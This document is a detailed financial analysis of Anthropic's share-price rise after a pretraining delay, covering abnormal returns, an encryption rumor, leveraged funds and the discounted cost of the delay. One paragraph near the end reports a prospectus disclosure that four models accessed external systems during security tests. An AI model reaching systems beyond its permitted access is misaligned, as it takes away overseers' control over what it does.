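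| Assumed β | Abnormal return against the Nasdaq Composite | Abnormal return against the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4% | 15.2% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 13.9% |

The general market explains little of the 15.9% rise under any of these assumptions. β would have to be almost 11 for the Nasdaq Composite to explain all of it.

That doesn't make the remainder unusual for this share. Its five earlier daily changes were −8.5%, −1.4%, −6.5%, +1.1% and +11.0%, which gives a sample standard deviation of 7.7%. A standard deviation of 2% would be ordinary for a large company with a long trading history.

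Monday's rise was 2.1 of these standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a move that large in either direction would happen by chance about one day in 26. But five days are too few to estimate a share's variability reliably, and correcting for the small sample with Student's t-distribution raises the probability to about one in nine. The abnormal return of 13% was 1.7 standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in six after the same correction. With only five earlier days, it would have to exceed 2.78 standard deviations to be statistically significant.

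Whether Monday's abnormal return is statistically significant depends heavily on Friday's 11% gain. Without Friday, the standard deviation drops to 4.4%, and Monday's abnormal return comes close to the threshold for significance or just passes it, depending on β. Leaving Friday out is defensible, because the encryption rumor may already have been moving the shares by then. But with a β of 2 and the Nasdaq-100 as the market, the abnormal return for November 23 is about −14%. The shares had therefore already moved as abnormally as they did on Monday, in the opposite direction, without an essay to explain it.

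### The technology rebound

A broad index is only a rough benchmark for an AI company on a day when AI shares in particular were recovering. Investors had worried throughout November about whether AI would earn enough to justify its cost, about high interest rates on borrowing for data centers, and about tougher rules after the Democrats' midterm victories. The S&P 500 was at one point more than 11% below its record, according to the Associated Press' *Wall Street sees first 2-day winning streak in 3 weeks* (2026). Nvidia lost over a quarter of its value that month.

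Many of these shares rebounded on November 30, with Micron rising 6.7%, Broadcom 3.8% and Seagate 10.6%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) also credits a strong survey of Chicago-area businesses and record online spending on Black Friday. Alphabet gained 7.35% after the investment bank Jefferies ranked its Gemini Neon model among the best available. The ranking should have been slightly bad news for Anthropic, a competitor. Choe's *U.S. stocks rise again to trim their big loss for November* (2026) reported that the market was already up 11 minutes after the open.

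Together, EconoTimes and the Associated Press reported closing changes for 11 chip, storage and optical-networking companies that supply the AI industry. Their shares rose by an unweighted average of 5.9%. Subtracting that average, instead of an index's gain, leaves about 10 percentage points of Anthropic's rise unexplained. This probably subtracts too much, because reporters tend to list the shares that moved most. Among 380 shares that 24/7 Wall St. tracks, only five gained more than 10% that day, and Anthropic's gain was the largest by about four percentage points.

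The rebound also explains Anthropic's gains in the morning better than those in the afternoon. At midday, according to Associated Press figures relayed by EconoTimes, Micron was up 7.3%, Broadcom 4.9% and Anthropic 9.9%. By the close, Micron and Broadcom had each lost some of their gains, while Anthropic had kept climbing and added another six percentage points.

Anthropic's recovery may also have lifted other AI shares. According to AiSeek, the CNBC commentator Jim Cramer argued that Anthropic had replaced Nvidia as the share to watch and that its recovery was making investors more optimistic about the whole market. If he was right, subtracting the gains of other AI shares also removes part of the response to Anthropic's own news. The same problem affects the longer comparison over the week to December 2, when Anthropic rose 34% and the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius gained 23% and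 18% (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*). Subtracting their average gain would attribute about three fifths of Anthropic's rise to a sector-wide rally. That estimate may be too high, because both companies sell computing power to AI developers and so benefit when investors think better of Anthropic.

### The encryption rumor

Much of the internet relies on RSA-2048 encryption, which is secure only as long as nobody can factor certain 617-digit numbers in a reasonable time. *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that over the weekend before the essay, Elon Musk posted that he had heard from a "few people" that an AI lab had an algorithm that could break it. Most versions of the story named Anthropic. By 6:13 on Monday morning in New York, the German financial site finanzen.net had published *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind*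 (2026), whose headline connects the rising shares with speculation about Bitcoin and a cryptic post, which came from an Anthropic security engineer.

Reuters then reported that Anthropic really was planning an announcement about encryption. *Anthropic计划就后量子加密的安全问题发布一项公告* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, carried the news at 9:54 a.m. New York time, 24 minutes after trading opened. The announcement concerned post-quantum encryption, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, rather than RSA. But many investors probably did not know the difference, and AiSeek cites a *New York Post* report that investors expected Anthropic to say it had broken a powerful form of encryption.

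Journalists linked the day's rise to different news from the same day. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, wrote that many factors were at work but singled out the rumor, and did not mention the delay. The Associated Press mentioned the delay alongside the 15.9% rise and did not mention the rumor there.

Other share prices are better evidence. Traders who believed that AI could break encryption would sell shares in companies tied to cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, and buy shares in digital security companies. On November 30, while technology shares generally rose, the crypto exchange Coinbase fell 2.9% and Strategy, which holds a large amount of Bitcoin, fell 2.5%. The security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike gained 11%, 10% and 8%. News of cyberattacks could also have lifted the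 security companies, but the combination of these gains and losses suggests that at least some investors were trading on the rumor. It doesn't show how much the rumor affected what they were willing to pay for Anthropic.

A company that could break the internet's encryption would face lawsuits and government intervention, so the rumor was not clearly good news. Traders may still have thought such a discovery would prove that Anthropic's models were ahead of everyone else's. They may also have bought a famous share because it was in the news, which is closer to Tangermann's explanation.

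Anthropic published the actual results that evening. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI tests future encryption limits* that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical shortcut in post-quantum standards. Older attacks remained faster at the key lengths in use, and Cloudflare said the work did not affect deployed systems. If the rumor had caused most of Monday's rise, the shares should have dropped on Tuesday. Instead they closed higher that day. In *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, Tangermann (2026) described them as "holding strong" that morning.

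That counts against the rumor as the main cause, but not decisively, because the encryption story kept growing. On December 2, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others called for faster adoption of post-quantum encryption. US security agencies said that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat." On Thursday, December 3, EconoTimes reported Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks up about 17% at midday, Coinbase down 8.5% and Strategy down 13.9%. These moves repeated Monday's pattern on a larger scale, and Anthropic closed up 8.3%. The encryption story may therefore explain part of the December gains better than Amodei's essay does.

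The rumor also makes it harder to tell why investors reacted to the delay as they did. Someone who had heard all weekend that Anthropic had a dangerous new capability, and then read on Monday that it was delaying its next model for security reasons, could easily have connected the two. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but traders acting quickly might have taken it as a sign of how powerful the models had become. The delay would then have raised the share price even if no investor valued caution.

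### Recovery from the first week

MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports six straight gains through December 3, two of them before the November 30 essay. About a quarter of the total dollar gain came before November 30, 37% came that day, and 37% came afterward.

An earlier fall in a share's price explains a later rise only if the price dropped for reasons that had little to do with the company's prospects, so that buyers saw a bargain. Some of the reasons for this fall were of that kind. Sirois cites a Reuters report that the bank responsible for steadying the new shares had closed the position it held for that purpose, which removed a source of support. Tangermann also blames the sell-off around the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Both pressures could fade within days, but that doesn't explain why the largest gain came on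 Monday instead of the following Wednesday. Friday's 11% move may also be partly due to the encryption rumor, which had been circulating for days.

New analyst coverage probably added little. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives & Co. published a favorable note on Monday with a year-end forecast of $120. That was 31% above Friday's close, but it was close to the average analyst target, which Sirois had put at $118.17 six days earlier. By December 2 the average had risen to $131.09, and Moadel counted 17 ratings, 14 of them some form of "buy." The higher targets could have encouraged buyers in December, but analysts also tend to raise their targets after a share price rises, so the increase may have been a result of the rise in price.

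### Few shares and automatic buyers

Anthropic's free float, the shares that people can trade, is small for a company of its size. Lee (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*, puts it at about 8.6% of all shares, the portion sold in the offering. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares, so the roughly 145 million that changed hands by early afternoon on November 30 equaled about 13% of the float. (Sirois gives a float of only 179 million, which doesn't fit the number sold.) When most owners can't sell, buyers have to bid the price up further to get the same number of shares.

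But the float was just as small during the first week, when it presumably made the falls steeper. Lee notes that the float and the other structural figures he discusses stayed the same while the shares rose 35% between November 25 and December 2. A small float can turn a 5% reaction into a 10% one, but it can't cause the reaction. The float will also grow, as up to 303 million more shares may become available from December 15. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned on the second day of trading that locked-up shares could weigh on the price for a year.

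Leveraged funds amplify moves in a similar way. Each promises a multiple of one share's daily return, such as twice its gain or, for people betting against the share, twice its loss. Ehsan (2026), in *Wall Street Already Has 10 Leveraged Anthropic ETFs Lined Up*, counted ten planned funds, half of them bearish, from five companies. The fund company Tradr launched one bullish and one bearish fund on November 23, with targets of plus and minus 200% of the daily move, as EconoTimes' *Tradr Expects Two 2X Anthropic ETFs to Begin Trading Monday* (2026) had described. Its rival Leverage Shares expected to start three more that day, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Leverage Shares prepares three Anthropic ETFs after Nasdaq debut* (2026).

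To keep its promise the next day, a fund must adjust its position around the close. If L is the multiple it targets, the amount it must buy is

L × (L − 1) × fund assets × the day's return

A fund with $100 million and a multiple of 2 holds $200 million of exposure to the share. After a 15.9% rise, its exposure is worth $231.7 million and its assets $131.7 million. It now needs $263.4 million of exposure, so it buys another $31.7 million. Under the formula, a fund of the same size with a multiple of −2 buys $95.2 million, because its assets have shrunk and it has to cut its bet against the share. Both bullish and bearish funds therefore buy after a rise and sell after a fall.

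These purchases could have pushed up the price late on Monday, after most of the gain had already happened, but they were probably small. All of Leverage Shares' American funds of this kind together held a little over $2.5 billion in June, so the week-old Anthropic funds probably held less than $1 billion. If they had held $1 billion, split evenly between funds with multiples of 2 and −2, they would have had to buy about $630 million of exposure, less than 5% of the roughly $14 billion traded by early afternoon.

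Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 are much larger. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets follow the index, and they must generally buy a company's shares when it joins. Nasdaq announced after the close on December 3 that Anthropic would join on December 21. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites estimates of about $6 billion in purchases, while JPMorgan's Min Moon expects more than $12 billion, according to 金融界's *Anthropic(ANT.US)将于本月获纳入纳指100，数十亿美元被动买盘蓄势待发* (2026). At the December 3 closing price, these purchases would be between 4% and 9% of the float.

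The announcement came too late to affect Monday's price or Thursday's regular session. The shares rose about 2% in after-hours trading once it was out, then fell sharply on Friday morning. But investors could have anticipated it, because rules that Nasdaq introduced earlier in the year let a large new company join the index after 15 trading days, and SpaceX had already done so. Some people probably bought Anthropic early to sell to the index funds later. That would have supported the price throughout the first two weeks, but nothing about the index changed on November 30.

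### How much the delay can account for

The causes differ in when investors could have acted on them.

| Cause | Known before Monday's open? | Could explain the climb after the open? | Could explain the December gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology rebound | Yes | Until about midday | Partly |
| Encryption story | Rumor yes, Reuters report no | Yes | Yes |
| Recovery from the first week | Yes | Weakly | Weakly |
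| Analyst coverage | Partly | Weakly | Partly |
| Small float | Yes | Only by amplifying other causes | Only by amplifying other causes |
| Leveraged funds | Yes | Near the close | Only by amplifying other causes |
| Nasdaq-100 entry | Predictable but not announced | No | Partly |
| Amodei's essay | Yes, shortly before | If investors absorbed it slowly | Weakly |

The rebound in technology shares probably accounts for between 1.5 and 6 percentage points of the 15.9%, depending on how it is measured. The essay, the encryption story, the minor causes and chance account for the other 10 to 14 points, but how much each contributed can't be determined from daily prices. Of the two larger candidates, the encryption story fits the afternoon better, because the rumor spread all day and stayed unresolved until the evening, while the essay was complete when it appeared. Even a precise estimate of the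 essay's effect would not isolate the effect of the delay, since Amodei also announced the release pause, the 14-day wait and the transfer of staff, and proposed new federal laws.

With a β of 2 and the correction for five earlier days, the 95% range around the 13% abnormal return runs from about −8% to +34%. The abnormal return includes everything specific to Anthropic, including ordinary noise. Because the range includes zero, the estimate can't establish that the company's news that day raised the share price, let alone that the delay did.

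Still, the size of the rise makes it less plausible that the delay caused a large loss. If the delay had cut Anthropic's value by 10%, everything else would have had to lift the shares by nearly 29% in a single session, and neither the rebound nor the rumor looks big enough for that. A 2% loss can't be ruled out, because the other causes would have had to add 18.3% instead of 15.9%, a difference too small to detect in a share that normally moves several percent a day.

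## What a six-week delay should cost

A 2% loss could go undetected in Anthropic's share price, so it helps to work out separately how large a loss investors had reason to expect. A delay costs shareholders something even if Anthropic eventually makes all the same sales, because money that arrives later is worth less to them now. A standard calculation puts this cost at about 1.4% of the company's value for a six-week delay. The true cost of the later revenue is probably lower, but permanently losing even a few customers could matter more.

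### The price of waiting

Suppose investors require a return of r per year for holding a share. A dollar that they will receive in s years is then worth e^(−rs) dollars to them today. If C(s) is the cash that the company generates at time s, its value is the sum of all those discounted amounts:

V = ∫ C(s) e^(−rs) ds

Now let every payment arrive t years later and change nothing else. Each term shrinks by the same factor, e^(−rt), so the whole value does too. The fraction lost is

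1 − e^(−rt)

With a discount rate r of 12% and a delay t of six weeks, or 0.115 years, the loss is 1.37%. The loss depends only on these two numbers and not on the shape of the cash flows, which helps because nobody knows what the company's revenue will be in ten years.

| Discount rate | Six weeks | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 12% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
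| 20% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

The 12% rate is a judgment, but a reasonable one for a young company. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026), a newsletter analysis of the prospectus by Cape Fear Advisors, calculates ten-year returns for an investor who buys at a $2 trillion valuation. If revenue is about $193 billion next year and then grows at Alphabet's best ten-year pace, the investor would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year. If revenue is only $82 billion next year, the return would be 2.2% to 4.5%, less than a government bond pays.

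Anthropic's market value before the announcement was about $1.21 trillion, so a 1.37% loss is $16.7 billion, or $1.26 a share. The figures in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) imply a starting value of $1.23 trillion, which would add only $0.2 billion to the loss.

### Why the formula overstates the timing cost

The delay doesn't postpone the cash Anthropic already holds, which the forecasting company FutureSearch put at $213 billion, including the proceeds of the offering. Subtracting that cash leaves about $1.0 trillion for the business itself and reduces the loss to $13.7 billion.

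The formula also counts six weeks of lost payments from existing customers, who kept paying. Anthropic's prospectus showed $33.2 billion in revenue for the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. More than half of that, $16.96 billion, came in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, customers pay about $7.7 billion every six weeks for models already on sale.

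Those sales bring in little profit for now. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, so six more weeks at the same level would add almost nothing to its value. Growth in sales of the existing models matters more, and it can continue while customers wait for the next one. Rijo puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Part of that growth came from customers moving to better models as Anthropic released them, though the figure doesn't show how much. But part of it presumably came from companies finding more uses for models they already had, which a later pretraining run doesn't interrupt.

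Anthropic also expects to make up some of the lost time. Suppose that four of the six weeks are lost for good, and that half of the business's value comes from sales whose timing depends on the next model. The loss is then 0.92% of $500 billion, or $4.6 billion. That is less than 0.4% of the company's market value, or about 35 cents a share. Both assumptions are guesses, but it is hard to find plausible ones that raise the timing cost to the full 1.4%.

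### Why six weeks can become a few days

A delay to one stage of a project delays the whole project only if everything else has to wait for that stage. Suppose Anthropic would have finished training a model in week 30, but the safeguards it needs for release won't be ready until week 34. If training now finishes in week 36, the six-week delay to training delays the release by only two weeks. Something like this could happen with Anthropic's next model, since the company had already paused general releases until its misuse classifiers improved.

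Research also continues during the wait. Engineers can keep improving existing models with reinforcement learning, and can use small models to test ways of making the large run more efficient. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on how well models predict text, he acknowledged that such limits would miss advances made outside pretraining (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

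The AI Futures Project estimated the delay's effect on AI progress as a whole. Lifland reports that in the group's model, the pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research and development continues, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

That is an estimate of when AI becomes dangerous, not of when Anthropic's next product will go on sale. The product could easily slip by several weeks while long-term progress barely slows, but long-term progress is worth much more to shareholders. *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (金融界, 2026) describes a valuation in which the finance professor Aswath Damodaran had Anthropic's revenue approaching $1 trillion a year by 2036, many times its current revenue. If all future cash flows slipped by 2 to 3 days, the formula would give a loss of $0.7 billion to $1 billion. A late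 product launch would add to that loss, but only for the weeks the product was missing.

Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continued the 14-day wait, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. By the formula, a four-week delay would cost shareholders $9.2 billion, roughly ten times as much as the pretraining delay.

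In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers keep working with the best AI model already deployed, which is only slightly behind the newest one. The total delay is still longer than 14 days because the wait recurs with each new AI model.

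### Computing power that Anthropic pays for anyway

Anthropic can delay a training run more easily than it can delay its infrastructure payments. Its committed infrastructure spending had reached $900.9 billion by listing day, according to EconoTimes, up from the $895.4 billion that Rijo found in the prospectus two weeks earlier. The earlier total excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* (Cirrone and Chu, 2026) describes the deals as non-cancelable, with payments due over years and decades.

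This makes the delay more expensive than the formula suggests, because the formula postpones costs along with income. Suppose Anthropic pays the $900.9 billion evenly over 20 years. At a 12% discount rate, those payments are worth about $341 billion today. If all sales slip by six weeks but none of the payments do, shareholders lose another 1.37% of $341 billion, or $4.7 billion. That is close to a worst case, since Anthropic's computing capacity would have to run six weeks ahead of its sales for two decades.

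A more direct estimate covers only the six weeks of the delay. The research company Sacra calculates that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure. That implies spending of about $9.9 billion for the quarter, or about $4.5 billion for six weeks. If 25% of the capacity stood idle throughout the delay, Anthropic would waste about $1.1 billion.

Anthropic has not published how much of its computing power goes to pretraining. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a purely illustrative breakdown for an AI company, in which 64% of computing power goes to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers. Even if Anthropic had left that whole 64% idle, it would have wasted $2.9 billion, or about 0.2% of its market value.

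The computing capacity set aside for pretraining probably didn't stand idle, because Anthropic had been short of computing power. Rijo quotes the company as attributing its third-quarter loss partly to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) also lists limited computing capacity among the reasons revenue growth slowed that quarter. If Anthropic could use the pretraining capacity to serve customers, or to rent less at short notice, it would recover part of the cost of the delay. Some of that capacity may not have been suitable for serving customers, since companies often arrange chips differently for large training runs.

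### Customers who do not come back

If a rival releases a better model first, some of Anthropic's customers may switch. The cost depends almost entirely on how long they stay away. FutureSearch reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by October. Losing a tenth of that for six weeks would cost about $0.9 billion in sales, and less in profit.

Permanent losses are far more expensive. Suppose Anthropic loses 1% of all its future revenue and its other costs fall in proportion, but its committed payments stay the same. The business is worth $1.0 trillion after subtracting those payments and about $1.34 trillion before. Shareholders lose 1% of the larger figure, or $13.4 billion, which is about what they would lose if the entire business ran six weeks late forever.

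Damodaran notes that Anthropic's five largest customers account for 25% of its revenue, an average of 5% each. If one of average size left and would otherwise have kept its share of revenue, the loss would be about $67 billion. Anthropic argues that companies come to depend on Claude too heavily to leave, but Damodaran thinks this hasn't been fully tested.

The third quarter is the best recent evidence on how customers respond when rivals catch up. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter, down from 144% growth the quarter before. Damodaran attributes the slowdown partly to OpenAI's gains in market share, along with the shortage of computing power and some companies' moves to cheaper open-source models. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's models had compared poorly with competitors' for a while. Customers do seem to notice which company has the better model. But revenue still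 rose by more than $5 billion even in that quarter, so a six-week delay seems unlikely to drive many of them away permanently.

Anthropic could still lose its lead because of the delay. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Rivals are less likely to overtake Anthropic if they delay too, and OpenAI said it had taken a similar step.

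### If January turns into March

Investors also had to allow for a longer delay, since Amodei said he was ready to wait beyond January. If they saw a 70% chance of a six-week delay, a 20% chance of three months and a 10% chance of six months, the expected loss under the formula would rise from 1.4% to 2.1%. For the business excluding its cash, that is $21 billion, more than 50% higher than if the delay were certain to last six weeks.

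Shareholders who read the essay alongside the announcement might reasonably have expected later models to be delayed too. In the essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Ten six-week delays would push cash flows after the last one back by more than a year and make them worth 13% less. The share price could then fall by much more than this one delay justifies, even if investors were rational.

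### What the delay might save

A delay can also make a company more valuable if it prevents something expensive, such as the theft of the model's weights, a release that causes serious harm, or an order to withdraw a model after customers rely on it. Investors had reason to take such risks seriously. As Radar Digital reported in October, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had accessed external systems during security tests.

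A theft of model weights would by itself probably cost shareholders less than one might expect, because Anthropic replaces its models every few months and old weights soon lose much of their commercial value. The larger danger is that someone uses the stolen weights in a major attack that leads to lawsuits or new laws, or frightens customers.

Even then, shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a catastrophe did $5 trillion of damage, most of the loss would fall on people who don't own the stock. A delay can therefore be bad for investors and still very good for everyone else.

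The benefit also depends on how Anthropic uses the time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that can take computing power for safety research either from its customers or from its work on more capable models. Taking it from capabilities work gives researchers more time to learn about safety before each new capability arrives, but customers get better services later. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. In one set of simulations, the probability of a catastrophe was 75% at full speed. Devoting a large amount of computing power to safety early, all of it taken from customers, cut that to 51%, within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities work.

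On those assumptions, slowing down adds little to what the company could achieve by giving safety researchers more computing power. That weakens the case for the delay as a way to improve alignment. It weakens the security case less, because protecting Anthropic's weights takes engineers and time more than chips.

### A worked balance

The next table puts the two sides together, using the $1.0 trillion value of the business without its cash. The inputs are illustrative.

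| Effect | Assumption | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Later sales | Half of the business's value arrives four weeks late | −$4.6 billion |
| Idle computing | A quarter of capacity is unused for six weeks | −$1.1 billion |
| Fewer disasters | The chance of an incident that destroys a quarter of the business's value falls from 8% to 5% | +$7.5 billion |
| Total before lost customers | | +$1.8 billion |

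On these numbers, the delay is slightly profitable if hardly any customers leave. Each 1% of revenue lost permanently costs $13.4 billion, so losing 0.13% would cancel the gain. At the third quarter's pace, that is about $90 million a year, or the revenue from nine customers paying $10 million each. Rijo reports that Anthropic had about 250 customers paying more than $10 million a year.

The result is just as sensitive to the benefit. If the delay lowered the chance of a disaster by one percentage point instead of three, the gain would be $2.5 billion, and Anthropic would lose $3.2 billion on the delay even if it lost no customers. Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows the chance of a disaster to within two percentage points, so a well-informed investor could have expected either a small gain or a small loss. An investor would have expected a loss of more than about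 2% only if they saw a real chance of Anthropic losing customers permanently or believed that many more delays were coming.

### Whether the share price could show it

Anthropic's share price moved too much from day to day for a loss of 1% or 2% to be detectable. Its daily changes before the announcement had a standard deviation of 7.7%, and a fall of 1.4% is less than a fifth of that. Researchers would need about 116 identical announcements by equally volatile companies for an average fall of 1.4% to be just statistically significant, and they would still miss a real effect of that size half the time. To detect it four times out of five, they would need around 240.

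The effect would be easier to detect in a less volatile share, but one announcement still wouldn't be enough. If a large, established company's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%, a 1.4% fall is well within the normal range. Researchers would need about eight such announcements for an average fall of that size to be statistically significant, and about 16 to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

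Researchers could also measure the reaction over minutes instead of days, since less unrelated news arrives in a shorter time. If Anthropic's daily share price movement were spread evenly over a regular session of six and a half hours, the standard deviation over ten minutes would be about 1.2%. A 1.4% reaction would stand out clearly only if traders completed it within about three minutes. Amodei's essay takes much longer than that to read, and he published it before the regular session, when fewer people were trading.

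One also cannot compare the price with Anthropic's true value, because estimates of it differ too widely. Damodaran valued the company at $1.48 trillion before the listing, but his range for revenue in 2036 ran from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, jokes that whether analysts arrive at $1 trillion or $1.5 trillion probably depends on whether they assume growth eventually settles at 3% or 3.5% a year.

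Small changes in investors' assumptions can affect a company's value more than a six-week delay does. If cash flows grow forever at a rate g and the discount rate is r, a company is worth next year's cash flow divided by r − g. With r at 12%, raising g from 3% to 3.5% adds 5.9% to the value, about four times what the delay takes away. Raising r by an eighth of a percentage point, from 12% to 12.125%, lowers the value by as much as the delay does. Investors can easily change their discount rate by that much in a morning because of interest-rate news unrelated to Anthropic.

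## What analysts and investors said

Anthropic's share price could not show what investors thought of the delay. Of the analysts and investors quoted in the press, only Ygal Arounian of the brokerage Wedbush discussed it, and he expected it to have little effect on revenue. No analyst attributed the rise in the shares to the delay.

### Before the announcement

Analysts at brokerages and research firms write notes for clients that usually include a rating, such as "buy" or "outperform," and a price target, the share price the analyst expects, usually within a year. Seyfferth (2026), in *New Street empfiehlt Anthropic-Aktie mit Kursziel 105 Dollar*, reports that New Street Research recommended Anthropic with a price target of $105 on November 17, two days before trading began. New Street expected Anthropic's revenue to exceed $500 billion in 2030.

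Arounian published his first note on November 23. According to 东方财富网, he argued that Anthropic's potential market was the pay of the world's knowledge workers, plus the value of making them more productive, and that the company had captured less than 1% of it. He expected many ups and downs, with winners and losers, but had almost no doubt that the AI industry would be built. He also thought Anthropic led in selling AI to businesses. The site's detailed account of the note doesn't mention safety or training schedules, although Anthropic had disclosed an earlier pretraining delay four weeks before.

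Canaccord argued similarly the next day that Anthropic could draw on companies' labor and operations budgets, as Moadel (2026) reported in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*. The shares still fell that day and closed below the offer price for the first time.

Chittum (2026), in *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’*, surveyed analysts and investors for *Fortune* after that close. Both phrases in the headline came from Scott Berg of the investment bank Needham, who compared Anthropic with Facebook. Facebook's shares fell 54% below their 2012 offer price within months, then rose for years once the company learned to make money from mobile ads. Evan Schlossman of the investment firm Neostellar Capital said only that short-term volatility was to be expected.

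The skeptics had other worries. Ken Mahoney, who runs Mahoney Asset Management, told Chittum that too much about Anthropic was unknown. He cited a *Financial Times* column estimating that the company would need more than $600 billion in annual revenue to earn an adequate return on its infrastructure commitments. Patrick Moorhead, chief analyst at Moor Insights, planned to sell his own shares, according to Moadel. Nvidia had just reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and Moorhead expected him to push harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

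A voluntary delay would make both worries worse, because competitors would gain time while the infrastructure bills continued. Yet neither Mahoney nor Moorhead is quoted as raising the possibility that Anthropic might choose to slow down. This omission is more significant than the optimists' silence, because both men were looking for reasons not to own the stock.

The fund manager Will Rhind thought such arguments mattered less than the market's mood. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Will Rhind on the Anthropic IPO* (2026), he pointed out that Nvidia's excellent results had barely moved its shares. He expected Anthropic's shares to rise at first and then fall sharply, and the first week bore out his prediction. His company, GraniteShares, sells leveraged funds to people who trade on such swings, so he was not a neutral observer.

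### On and after November 30

Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives & Co. published a note on Anthropic the day Amodei's essay appeared. According to AiSeek's summary, he called the company the stock market's first direct investment in the value of intelligence and pointed to its rapid revenue growth. Analysts often send out notes before trading opens, so he may well have finished this one before the essay was published.

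Rob Oliver of the investment bank Baird also began covering the shares that week. In MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), he calls the company a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears," but he gives only optimistic reasons for buying the shares. He thought investors were "too bearish" about AI and expected a strong year for its adoption. He also cited strong business demand and how quickly customers adopt Anthropic's new models, which frequently rank first on leaderboards.

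The CNBC commentator Jim Cramer was also enthusiastic, but he had been before the essay. By November 29 he was arguing that Anthropic's 11% gain on Friday challenged doubts about AI spending, according to EconoTimes' *Cramer Says Nvidia Gain, Anthropic Rebound Challenge AI Spending Doubts* (2026). *Der neue Sheriff der Börse!* (2026) reports that after Monday's gain he called the stock Wall Street's new pacesetter. He also said the recovery challenged the view that companies building AI models can't produce lasting economic value. He was largely repeating Friday's argument with a larger gain to support it, so the delay probably had little to do with what he said.

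Arounian commented on the delay in another client note, which MarketWatch reported on December 1. He did not expect "material impacts" to revenue, though he thought that could change if Anthropic extended its delays. He also said that expectations already allowed for short delays, given the company's track record.

The table lists the analysts' notes by date. The implied gain compares each target with the last closing price before the note, except where marked.

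| Date | Firm | Rating | Price target | Implied gain | Main argument reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 17 | New Street | Buy | $105 | 27% (from the $83 offer price) | Growth |
| Nov 23 | Wedbush | Outperform | $120 | 37% (from that day's close) | Growth |
| Nov 24 | Canaccord | Buy | $135 | 54% | Growth |
| By Nov 24 | Oppenheimer | Outperform | $150 | 71% | None quoted |
| By Nov 25 | Needham | Buy | $150 | 83% | Growth |
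| Nov 30 | Yorkville Ives | Favorable | $120 by year end | 31% | Growth |
| Week of Nov 30 | Baird | Buy | about $124 | 13% (from about $110) | Growth |
| By Dec 1 | Wedbush | – | – | – | The delay |

Price targets are too coarse to reflect a six-week delay. Every target in the table is a multiple of $5, except Baird's, which is calculated here from a percentage. Delaying all of Anthropic's cash flows by six weeks would cost $1.26 a share under the standard discounting formula. An analyst who accepted that figure would probably leave a $120 target unchanged, so an unchanged target doesn't show that the analyst thought the delay would cost shareholders nothing.

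### Does the delay affect revenue?

Arounian's forecast looks right for the next few months. Anthropic kept selling its current models, as Rojas notes, and the delayed model was months away from earning any revenue.

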